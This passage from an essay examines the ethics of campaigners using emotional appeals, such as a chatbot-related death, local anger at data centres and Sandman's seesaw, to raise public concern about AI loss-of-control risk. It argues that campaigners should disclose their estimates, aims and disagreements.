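To tell the story without deceiving listeners, a campaigner can say, "A teenager died after confiding in a chatbot. I don't know how common that is, and it may be very rare. I want companies to test for it before they release these products." Some listeners will still overestimate the risk, because one caveat doesn't cancel the effect of a vivid story, but the campaigner is at least no longer encouraging the mistake.

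### Borrowing anger from another cause

Using such a death to win support for rules about loss of control raises a further problem, because the audience cares about one danger while the campaigner cares mainly about another. The fourth message has the same problem.

This isn't inherently dishonest. Political coalitions consist largely of people who support the same law for different reasons. Trippenbach and colleagues also found that people see AI as part of a wider set of pressures that make life less stable, so residents who oppose a data centre may not regard loss of control as a separate subject. They may already object to companies that impose risks without asking, and that objection applies to both data centres and loss of control.

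The political theorist Keith Dowding argues that fair persuasion in a democracy requires, among other things, that persuaders appeal only to reasons they accept and emotions they share. By this test, a campaigner who privately thinks a data centre's water use is trivial shouldn't make residents angry about it. If he resents companies that make decisions without consulting the public, he can appeal to that resentment.

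He should also tell the residents what he mainly wants. Otherwise they can't judge how far to trust his advice when their interests differ from his. Suppose the developer offers to pay for new power lines and cut everyone's electricity bill. The residents might be wise to accept, but a campaigner who needs them angry has a reason to advise against it.

The residents should be able to support the new law for a reason that bears on it. Resentment of noise from cooling fans is not a reason to require tests of whether an AI system resists correction. If the campaigner gets their signatures by letting them confuse the two issues, he has done what Renzo describes, even if the law is good.

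### Saying one thing to prompt another

The last message uses Sandman's seesaw, in which an ambivalent listener responds to the side the speaker emphasizes by thinking of the other side. Everything in the message is true, and it includes the low probability, which alarmists tend to omit. It is acceptable on Noggle's account as long as the speaker thinks the resulting alarm is appropriate.

The tactic looks worse on the covert account. The speaker stresses how unlikely the catastrophe is because he hopes the listener will dwell on how awful it would be, and explaining this would probably weaken the effect. But she has both facts and can defend her conclusion, so the message is much less objectionable than the suicide presented as typical, which works only if she gets a fact wrong. The speaker has little to apologise for if he would have mentioned the low probability anyway, but he is lying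 about his feelings if he insists that he isn't worried in order to worry her.

### Apathy as a distortion

The best defence of raising outrage is that people who feel nothing about a serious danger aren't judging it neutrally. Sandman observes that drivers don't so much underestimate familiar risks as "fail to estimate them at all". More statistics won't help someone who isn't thinking about the danger, but a frightening film in a driving class might.

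Noggle's account supports this defence. If focusing on something irrelevant is a failure of attention, so is missing something important. A campaigner who makes people notice a real danger brings their attention closer to the ideal and gives them more to reason with. On this view, a vivid warning about AI doesn't bypass reason, just as a shout of "Car!" doesn't.

A pedestrian warned about a car can look up and see it, but a campaigner who says people are too calm about AI is relying on his own estimate of the hazard, which other informed people reject. Suppose a listener rates her fear of AI at 3 out of 10. One campaigner thinks the chance of extinction is 10% and wants to raise her fear to 7. Another thinks the chance is negligible, fears that regulation will delay new medicines, and wants to lower it to 1. Both can sincerely claim to be correcting a distortion. If both appeal only to emotion,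 her final level of fear will depend on which of them is better at it or has more money.

Any campaigner can claim that the public is dangerously apathetic. Sandman's list of recent warnings about unlikely catastrophes includes measles, climate change, Ebola, Islamic State, and transgender people in public bathrooms. The people who issued these warnings could all have made that claim, but few readers will think all the warnings were justified.

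Sincere belief isn't much protection against manipulating people either. Sandman assumed that the CDC's officials believed e-cigarettes were so bad that "they stop noticing the ways in which their attack is less than honest". Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone on Earth has an even stronger motive not to notice when their own warnings are less than honest.

These objections show that being right about the hazard can't be a campaigner's whole defence, because the listener has no way to check whether he is right. They don't require him to speak without emotion, but he also has to leave her able to disagree with him.

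### When the defence succeeds

He can do this by giving his estimate, explaining where it comes from and mentioning the main disagreement. A listener who trusts the superforecasters more than the AI specialists can then be less frightened than he is. This makes the warning less forceful, but if he leaves these things out, he is asking her to accept his level of fear on faith.

The emotion also has to be about the thing that justifies it. Fear should come from the evidence that people might lose control of AI, and anger from something a developer has done. A campaigner who shows the film about the robot should then say which parts were invented and give the real reasons for concern. The action he asks for should address the danger he has described.

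A speaker who tells a boy's story to warn about AI risk should be willing to explain to his audience why he chose it. He could openly say that the story makes the problem hard to ignore, but not that he chose it to make them think such cases happen all the time. He should also accept the same method from an opponent, such as a patient who truthfully and movingly describes the treatment that AI research might bring her.

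Finally, someone who claims to be matching outrage to the hazard must sometimes reduce outrage. If a campaigner thinks the chance of extinction is 5% and meets a student who has stopped planning for the future because he is sure everyone will be dead by 2035, the campaigner should tell him that he will probably live. A campaigner who would rather leave the student terrified, because terrified people come to marches, isn't matching outrage to the hazard.
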